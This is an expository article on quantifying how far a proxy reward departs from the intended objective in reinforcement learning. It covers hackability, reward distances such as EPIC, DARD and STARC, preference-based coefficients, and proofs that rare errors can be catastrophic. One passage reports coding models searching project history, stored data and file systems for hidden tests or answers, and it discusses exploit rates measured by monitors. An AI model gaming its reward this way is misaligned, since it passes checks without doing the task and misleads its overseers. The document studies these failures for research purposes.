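# Measuring how far a proxy reward departs from the intended objective

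## Proxy reward, true reward and the different things called the gap

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned more of it. Designers can seldom write down a reward that captures all they want, so they train on a measurable substitute, the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is the score that would express the intended objective. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy in ways that fail the objective. A *severity index* is any number meant to measure how bad the gap between the two rewards is. Researchers have proposed many such indices but have not agreed on a standard, partly because they use "the gap" to mean several different things.

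*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, so a designer might reasonably choose speed as the proxy. When the cars were trained for high average speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below its level under the ordinary driving policy.

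*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common proxies for language models: a reward model fitted to human preferences between answers, the verdict of another AI model, and an automatic checker such as a set of unit tests. Coding agents mostly train on the last kind. They earn the reward when their code passes the tests, but the designers want them to solve the problem.

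In a simulator, researchers write both rewards and so know the true one exactly. Outside simulators, nobody observes the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls it an idealisation that researchers approximate with independently written tests, expert review or other imperfect measures. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), "true reward" is the share of exactly correct answers on a set of school mathematics problems that the researchers used only for evaluation. A severity index computed from such an approximation will also contain its errors.

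### Policies, returns and optimisation pressure

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses actions: for each state of its environment, it gives a probability to each possible action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, and a stochastic one may vary. Running a policy through an episode yields a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \ldots$, and the *return* of the episode is their discounted sum

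$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Since chance enters both the policy and the environment, the usual figure of merit is the average over episodes, the *expected return* $J(\pi)$ of policy $\pi$. One policy has two of these, a proxy return and a true return, because the same behaviour earns different amounts under the two reward functions.

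*Optimisation pressure* is how hard training has pushed a policy towards high proxy reward. Researchers measure it by the number of training steps, by the distance from the starting policy, or by the weakness of the regularisation, a term in the training objective that holds the policy back. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use the weakness of the regularisation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their two methods, the policy earns a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, and they define the pressure as $e^{-\alpha}$. When $\alpha$ is very large, the pressure is near 0 and the policy acts almost at random. As $\alpha$ falls towards 0, the pressure approaches 1 and the policy approaches the best one for the proxy.

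Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues illustrate it with exams. Marks normally track knowledge, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding pattern is that the true return rises with the proxy return at first, then peaks and falls while the proxy return keeps rising. This doesn't always happen. Wahi gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Such a proxy gives every output the wrong value but ranks them all correctly, so using it to pick outputs does no systematic harm, however long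 the search.

### Putting two returns on one scale

Average speed comes in kilometres per hour and commute time in minutes, so subtracting one from the other means nothing. Even two scores without units may have different zero points. The usual repair is *min-max normalisation*, which sets the worst attainable policy to 0 and the best to 1:

$$\bar J(\pi) = \frac{J(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}.$$

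Each reward's returns are normalised with that reward's own minimum and maximum. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a household robot that earns 1 for cleaning the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen, its return is 4. The lowest possible return is 0 and the highest is 6, so the normalised return is 4/6, or about 0.67.

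The formula requires the best and worst attainable returns. A computer can calculate these in a small simulated world, but nobody can calculate them for a language model writing essays, so researchers rescale rewards in other ways, such as dividing each reward by its value at the start of training. Two studies that both report "normalised" returns may therefore have normalised them quite differently.

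### Hackability, a yes-or-no answer

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and it involves no degrees at all. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that raising its return can never lower the true return.

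Suppose the owner values all three rooms equally, at 1 each, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 2, so the rewards are hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone.

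The proxy is no longer safe once the robot may act at random. Compared with cleaning the kitchen every day, cleaning the attic on half of all days raises the proxy return from 0 to 0.5 but halves the true return. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, meaning that every policy gets the same return from it, or if the two rewards rank all policies identically. Their summary of the result mentions only the first exception.

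A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the policy's *visit count*, the discounted number of times it takes that action in that state. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts, and each reward function has one fixed direction in which return increases fastest. If all stochastic policies are available, one can start from a policy that gives every action some probability and change its visit counts slightly in any feasible direction. If the proxy and true rewards have different directions, some small change raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. This is impossible only when the directions match, so that both rewards rank policies identically, or when one reward has no direction because every policy earns the same return.

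The theorem still holds when the policy set is narrowed to policies that come close to the best proxy return, or to policies that are nearly deterministic, because each of these sets still leaves room for small changes in every direction. It fails for finite sets of policies, where an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, a condition added by *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). But training usually adjusts action probabilities continuously, so the finite case is of limited help.

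### Why a matter of degree is necessary

Almost every imperfect proxy is therefore hackable, so designers cannot use hackability to decide which proxies to worry about. Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive" for this reason.

The verdict also ignores the size of the mistake. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room, while the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and some larger number for the kitchen. The proxy becomes hackable when the kitchen's value passes 2.5, because it then ranks attic plus bedroom above a kitchen that is worth more than both. Choosing the attic and bedroom over the kitchen loses 0.01 of true reward if the kitchen is worth 2.51 and 97.5 if it is worth 100, but the verdict is the same. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and in both cases here a robot that fully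 maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also the best outcome by the true reward.

They also note that their definition treats the two rewards symmetrically, although one kind of mismatch is more dangerous than the other. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return makes a pair hackable, but training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. For example, a robot trained to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They suggest two ways to soften the definition, each of which replaces its yes-or-no answer with a quantity. One ignores reversals that lower the true return by less than some threshold. The other counts the policies that the proxy misorders, weighted by the chance that training reaches them.

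### Five questions in one word

Which quantity to measure depends on what someone means by asking how big the gap is. The question can mean any of these:

1. How different are the two reward functions?
2. Is there any pair of policies that they rank in opposite order?
3. How far did true return fall during training?
4. How bad is the final policy?
5. How often, and how gravely, do single episodes go wrong?

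Hackability concerns only whether the proxy and true rewards can rank policies in opposite orders. A *reward distance* measures the difference between the reward functions themselves, without training any policy. Papers also disagree on the sign of the difference. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap" for each output as true reward minus proxy reward, while *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a "reward gap" for each state and action as proxy minus true.

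A proxy that differs only slightly from the true reward can still cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment with an instrumental goal that is useful only as a step towards a terminal one. If the proxy gives even a slight reward for being at the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there permanently and never achieves what the designer wanted. Conversely, the constant added in Wahi's proxy can be arbitrarily large without causing any loss.

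Loss during training is measured over the whole training curve. One measure is the *drop height*, the fall in normalised true return from its peak to the end of training. It is easy to confuse with the *signed gap*, which is proxy return minus true return for one policy on a common scale. The signed gap can widen while the true return is still improving, if the proxy return improves faster. *Pessimism's Paradox* tracks a "Goodhart gap" of this kind at every training step. Wahi distinguishes between the largest signed gap anywhere in a class of policies, the signed gap that optimisation actually reaches, and the largest fall in true reward during optimisation. In general, knowing one of these does not determine the others.

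Whether the final policy passes or fails can depend on what it is compared with. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a "performance gap", the true reward lost by optimising a model for the proxy instead of the true reward. This is a form of *regret*, a shortfall from a better policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that a shortfall from the best policy does not show whether a policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic, since a policy can fall well short of the best and still do good. Laidlaw and colleagues set the threshold at the policy the designers started from.

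These measures are all averages, which can look acceptable even when individual episodes go badly wrong. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model went looking for it anyway. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, some inspected its stored data directly, and some searched the file system for hidden tests. The models differed in whether they did this, how often, and how far they escalated, and each of these can be scored separately. The share of episodes in which a system games its reward is its *exploit rate*. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat while carrying out complex tasks. But even a 1% rate, which looks harmless in a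 test of a hundred tasks, means ten thousand bad episodes in a million. The measured rate also depends on how cheating is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to label both whole episodes and single actions as cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A household robot earns proxy reward for the dust it collects, and its true reward is how clean and orderly the owner finds the home. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes how such a robot may dump dirt on the floor and sweep it up again because that maximises its score. Suppose the designers save the robot's policy at five points in training, the first before any learning, when the robot acts at random.

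| Policy or situation | Proxy return (attainable range 0 to 100) | True return (attainable range 0 to 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 (random policy) | 10 | 10 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 30 | 25 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 50 | 40 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 70 | 30 |
| Checkpoint 5 (end of training) | 90 | 16 |
| No robot in the home | – | 20 |
| A world unrelated to the owner's wishes | – | 5 |

The last two rows are *reference values*, fixed levels of true return for judging a result. Both follow ideas from Marklund and colleagues. Without a robot, the residents keep tidying as they always have, and the true return is 20. If the home's contents bore no relation to what the owner wants, the true return would be 5. That is still above 0, the worst attainable return, because reaching 0 would take a robot that deliberately worked against the owner.

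Checkpoints 3 and 4 are enough to show that the two rewards are hackable, because the proxy return rises between them while the true return falls. How serious this is depends on what the final robot is compared with. By the end of training, it serves its owner better than it did when it moved at random, far worse than it did at checkpoint 3, and somewhat worse than having no robot at all. The table doesn't show returns for single episodes, so a true return of 16 could come from a robot that does a mediocre job every day, or from one that cleans well on most days and empties its bin over the carpet on the others.

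## Comparing the two reward functions before training

The most direct way to judge a proxy is to train a policy on it and then measure the policy's true return. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out several faults. Training takes a lot of computation. If the policy does badly, the cause may be the training algorithm rather than the proxy. And a policy that does well at first may do badly when conditions change. Suppose the true reward ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, while the proxy ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on the proxy correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable after deployment, the policy will go to C, the worst of the three. A reward distance compares the two reward functions directly, without training a policy.

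### Why plain numerical distance fails

Suppose the household robot cleans exactly one room a day, and its true reward is 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. The table compares three pairs of rewards using the *L2 distance*, which is the obvious measure, and the Pearson distance, a better one that runs from 0 to 1. To calculate the L2 distance, we subtract the rewards room by room, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The Pearson distance is in the last column, and its formula is given below, with EPIC.

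| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy reward | Ranking of rooms | L2 distance | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 6 | identical | 3.74 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | bedroom and kitchen swapped | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 | reversed | 0.07 | 1 |

The largest L2 distance in the table comes from doubling every reward, which doesn't change what the robot should do. The smallest is between two rewards that rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that multiplying a reward by a large enough constant makes its L2 distance from the original as large as one likes without changing the ranking of any policies. Shrinking a reward and its negative towards 0 makes the distance between them as small as one likes, although they still rank policies in opposite orders.

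### Changes that leave the ranking of policies intact

A useful distance should ignore every change that makes no difference to the ranking of policies. Multiplying by a positive number is one such change. Another is *potential shaping*, which designers use to speed up learning by rewarding progress. Write $R(s,a,s')$ for the reward that the system receives when it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and lands in state $s'$. Potential shaping assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

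$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the potential is higher near the kitchen, the robot earns a bonus for approaching the kitchen and pays for moving away, so it cannot profit by walking back and forth. Over an endless episode, the shaping terms cancel one after another:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, which depends only on where episodes start. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case where every state has the same potential.

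The remaining change is *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Suppose a door opens half the time when the robot pushes it. One reward function gives a reward of 2 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut, and another gives 1 either way. The average reward for pushing is 1 under both, so switching between them doesn't change any policy's expected return. Transitions that cannot happen may have any reward.

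Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that, within a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if scaling, shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. A distance between reward functions will therefore report false differences if it doesn't ignore all three changes, and miss real ones if it ignores any others.

The distances below all work in three steps. They first *canonicalise* each reward, replacing it with a standard version that all its harmless variants share. They then *normalise* this version, dividing it by its size to remove differences in scale. Finally, they *measure* how far apart the two standardised rewards are. Each distance is a *pseudometric*, which behaves like an ordinary distance except that two different reward functions can be at distance 0.

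### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical version of a reward is

$$C_{\text{EPIC}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ a random action, all independent of one another. The term $R(s,A,S')$ averages to the typical reward for leaving state $s$. Raising the potential of $s$ by 1 lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and this average by 1, so subtracting the average cancels the shaping. The term with $s'$ does the same for the state of arrival, and the last term removes constant shifts.

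EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it into the Pearson distance:

$$D_\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation already ignores scale, so the formula needs no separate normalisation step. The distance is 0 for a perfect correlation, 0.5 for a correlation of 0.5, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for a perfect negative correlation. It rises steeply as the correlation falls from 1, so a correlation of 0.98 already gives a distance of 0.1.

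Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a small grid world and found a distance of 0.27 between them. The two rewards have the same best policy as long as every step goes where the agent intends. If the agent may slip, the best policies differ, because one reward heavily penalizes falling off a "cliff", which makes a detour worthwhile. Someone who used the rollout method only in the world without slipping would have concluded that the two rewards were equivalent.

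They also proved that a small EPIC distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\;D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the rewards, and $K$ is large when the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that the two policies make often. The bound is loose. If every reward is either 1 or −1, no two returns can differ by more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, so even with $K$ at its minimum of 1, the bound is informative only for distances below 1/8, which requires a correlation above about 0.97.

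Poor coverage can make the distance misleading. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to show this, in a maze where the agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. When they sampled transitions from a random policy, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a reward they had fitted to labelled examples (0.036). But policies trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for policies trained on the fitted reward and −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. Mirage's distance fell to 0.00005 when they sampled from an expert policy, because an expert hardly ever goes near the remote spot. The distance was large (0.40) only when they sampled from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

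### DARD

EPIC pairs up states at random, so it needs rewards for moves that cannot happen, such as a home robot jumping instantly across a room. A reward model learned from data has never encountered such a move, and its output there may be close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to pick plausible next states:

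$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Now $S'$ is a state the system could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The final step is again the Pearson distance.

Wulfe and colleagues tested EPIC and DARD in Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must touch a target. They trained one policy on a reward learned from numerical labels and another on a reward learned from preferences between episodes. The first policy earned a true return of 82.3, about the same as training on the true reward, and the second earned only 32.8. With transitions from random actions, EPIC incorrectly put the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182). DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one. That difference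 of 0.014 accompanied a gap of almost 50 points in return, so the order of the distances was much more informative than their size.

DARD also has weaknesses. Wulfe and colleagues found it unsuitable where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves towards a goal in tiny time steps, because canonicalising then removes almost everything except the noise. Skalse and colleagues add that the last term of the formula pairs a state reachable from $s$ with one reachable from $s'$, and a move between them may still be impossible. They construct a three-state loop in which two rewards differ only on impossible moves, yet DARD gives them a positive distance. Nobody had proved a regret bound for DARD either.

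### STARC and its two guarantees

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances whose canonicalisation removes redistribution as well as shaping. The main example is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It uses the *value function* $V^\pi(s)$, the expected return of some fixed policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onwards:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'\sim\tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

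Here $\tau(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Averaging over it removes redistribution, and the value function acts as a potential that cancels any shaping. The fixed policy can be any policy at all, including one that acts at random. The distance is then

$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\ \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right),$$

where $n$ measures the size of a reward and $m$ the distance between two of them. Both can be the ordinary L2 kind. Another choice for $n$ is the difference between the best and worst attainable return, the same range that min-max normalisation uses. A reward that canonicalises to 0 everywhere simply stays at 0.

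For the robot that cleans one room a day, the EPIC, DARD and VAL canonicalisations all reduce to subtracting the average reward, provided the random action and VAL's fixed policy pick each room equally often. The true reward 1, 2, 3 becomes −1, 0, 1, and the swapped proxy 1, 3, 2 becomes −1, 1, 0. After dividing each by its length, the L2 distance between them is 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the Pearson distance of 0.5. Every STARC distance agrees, up to constant factors, with the angle between the two rewards' directions in the space of visit counts. Karwowski and colleagues use this angle to study training.

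What sets STARC apart is a pair of guarantees about the worst loss that could follow from trusting the proxy. Let $R_1$ be the true reward and $R_2$ the proxy. A distance $d$ is *sound* if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the proxy rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

It is *complete* if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$ satisfies

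$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\cdot\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2).$$

(A further clause requires a distance of 0 between two rewards that are both indifferent among all policies.) Soundness means that when the distance is tiny, switching to a policy that scores higher under the proxy cannot lose a large share of the attainable return under the intended reward. Completeness means that the distance is large only if some such switch could lose a large share.

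These guarantees cover all pairs of policies, not only the best ones. Under the swapped proxy, a fully trained robot cleans the bedroom instead of the kitchen and loses 1 out of a range of 2 in true reward, or 50%. A robot that tosses a coin each day to choose between the attic and the bedroom gets an average proxy reward of 2, the same as for cleaning the kitchen every day, but its average true reward is 1.5 instead of 3, a loss of 75%. A robot whose training stops early could end up with a policy like this, which Gleave and colleagues' bound doesn't cover because it applies only to fully optimised policies.

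Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that EPIC is neither. EPIC's bound on the loss grows with the overall size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should count as large if it is most of the difference between what those two policies earn, however big the individual rewards are. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

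This criticism is fair, but the two methods have different purposes. EPIC's bound applies even to environments that nobody has tested. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can bound regret from below in all environments at once, because if every action leads to a random state, all policies earn the same and regret is zero. STARC avoids this problem by taking the environment's dynamics into account, so its guarantee holds for one environment at a time. A designer who computes a STARC distance in a simulator has to compute it again if the real building works differently. The guarantee also concerns losses relative to the attainable range, so it does not establish whether the final policy does better or worse than a reference value such as having no robot.

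Any distance that is both sound and complete can differ from STARC only by constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. But constant factors can be large, and experiments in the same paper show that it matters which STARC metric is used.

### How well the distances predict regret

In their main experiment, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They tried 223 measures, most of them built by combining different canonicalisations, norms and distances, and correlated each with the regret of the best policies. With L2 norms, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the VAL canonicalisation. VAL gave a higher correlation than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and distance.

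The choice of norm also mattered a great deal. Replacing L2 with L1, which adds up absolute differences instead of squares, raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. Combining EPIC's canonicalisation with norms that use only the largest entry lowered its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052, making it almost useless as a predictor. Anyone reporting such a distance therefore needs to name all three steps, not just the canonicalisation.

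Computing these distances exactly is feasible only in small environments. In Reacher, where states and actions are continuous, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate a STARC distance from samples. They compared the true reward with four others:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less valuable target | 1.26 |
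| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The distances are in the expected order, but the first should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise adds up because the estimate sums absolute values. That can't fully explain the errors, since the exact distance between a reward and its negative is 2 and the estimate was lower. Noise seems to have moved the estimates at both ends of the scale toward the middle. Such estimates can still rank candidate proxies, but a designer who accepted only proxies with a distance below, say, 0.5 would have rejected one that is equivalent to the true reward.

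EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data lack most of the transitions that they average over. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, although an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. They propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which adds more averaging terms to tolerate patchy samples. They set STARC aside because estimating a value function can take nearly as much computation as the training that a reward distance is supposed to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider this computation acceptable because VAL needs the value function of only one fixed policy and does not have to improve that policy.

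### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

EPIC, DARD and STARC all require the true reward in a form that a computer can evaluate. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore recommends reward distances for datasets that include ground-truth rewards. Most designers do not have the true reward in this form, though they may have a person who can watch two episodes and pick the better one.

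Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built a measure on such judgements, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, the candidate reward ranks the same pairs by return, and the coefficient measures their agreement with a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b:

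$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. Rescaling the reward doesn't change it, and neither does potential shaping, as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

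In one example, a self-driving car receives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option has a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The four options form six pairs, and the reward ranks five of them the same way as a person with that preference. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The one disagreement is about whether a 10% risk of crashing is acceptable, yet it has the same weight as any other pair.

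Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps designers by asking 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent must eat and drink. The practitioners also saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, which the researchers derived from the task's own score in place of an expert's opinion. Given only the reward functions, practitioners picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. When they also saw the coefficient, they picked it 93% of the time, and a chart of the two rankings raised this to 95%. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with the chart.

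Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than designing one. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. One of the researchers played the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the rewards of the six practitioners who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who did not. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Setting the weights also remained laborious, taking 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that can be used to train a reward model directly.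 Checking such a model independently would require a new set of preferences.

The coefficient can also reduce the number of training runs needed. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many candidate rewards for a racing game where a full training run takes about ten days. They scored each candidate against preferences collected in earlier rounds and trained agents only on the best-scoring ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a simulator's own reward. Its method scored highest in two of three control tasks, with 0.72 for walking and 0.63 for standing upright.

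All these scores depend on which trajectories people compare. Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 varied trajectories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200 in their grid world, but they warn that trajectories from one region can hide misalignment elsewhere. Mirage exposed the same weakness in EPIC. Even a comparison that covers every state may not be enough if it only counts how often the two rewards disagree.

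### Rare disagreements can cost everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues worked out how much protection a low rate of disagreement offers in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. The designers can guarantee only that the proxy value differs from the true value in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. An optimiser moves probability towards states with high proxy value, and as its power grows without limit, all the probability ends up on the states with the highest proxy value. The proxy is *catastrophic* if this drives the expected true value down to the lowest true value of any state, regardless of the optimiser and the starting probabilities.

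In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. Each can send a train straight on or make it turn. An unnecessary turn causes delay, and if both trains turn, they collide.

| Switch setting | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

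The proxy gives three of the four states the correct value, but it gives the crash the highest value, so a system that maximises the proxy will crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues proved that if no state has a perfect true value of 1 and the true values are not all the same, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when $\beta \ge 1/|X|$, where $|X|$ is the number of states. One wrong state is enough, so a guarantee strict enough to exclude every catastrophic proxy would exclude every imperfect one. Perfect states give some protection, because a catastrophic proxy has to undervalue all of them as well as overvalue a bad one. If there are $k$ perfect states and at least three different true values, the threshold rises to $(k+1)/|X|$.

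In a world with continuous states, designers cannot rule out every catastrophic proxy by requiring the proxy to be within a tolerance $\alpha$ of the true value on all but a fraction $\beta$ of sampled states, however small they make $\alpha$ and $\beta$. One catastrophic proxy that meets the requirement is, roughly, the true value function with a very thin spike added where the true value is lowest.

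The measures from earlier in this section do better on the junction than the rate of disagreement does. If the system picks one of the four settings, the Pearson distance between the two rewards is about 0.75 and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0, and either would alarm a designer. In larger environments, however, the Pearson distance can be small even when the proxy leads to the worst outcome. Suppose there are twenty switches, and so more than a million settings, with true values spread out as in the table. If the proxy wrongly ranks a single crash as the best outcome, the Pearson distance drops to about 0.0014, while the loss from maximising the proxy is still the whole attainable range. The Pearson distance is itself a STARC distance in this setting, and soundness still holds, but only because the constant $U$ is at least 700. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if the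 designer knows how large $U$ is in that environment.

Proxies can also fail without a spike. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant's AI system whose proxy rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The owners value both too, but the proxy trades them off at a different rate. They show that any efficient compromise, meaning one where neither quantity can rise without the other falling, is optimal under some proxy that rewards both. This includes the extreme where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction is at its lowest.

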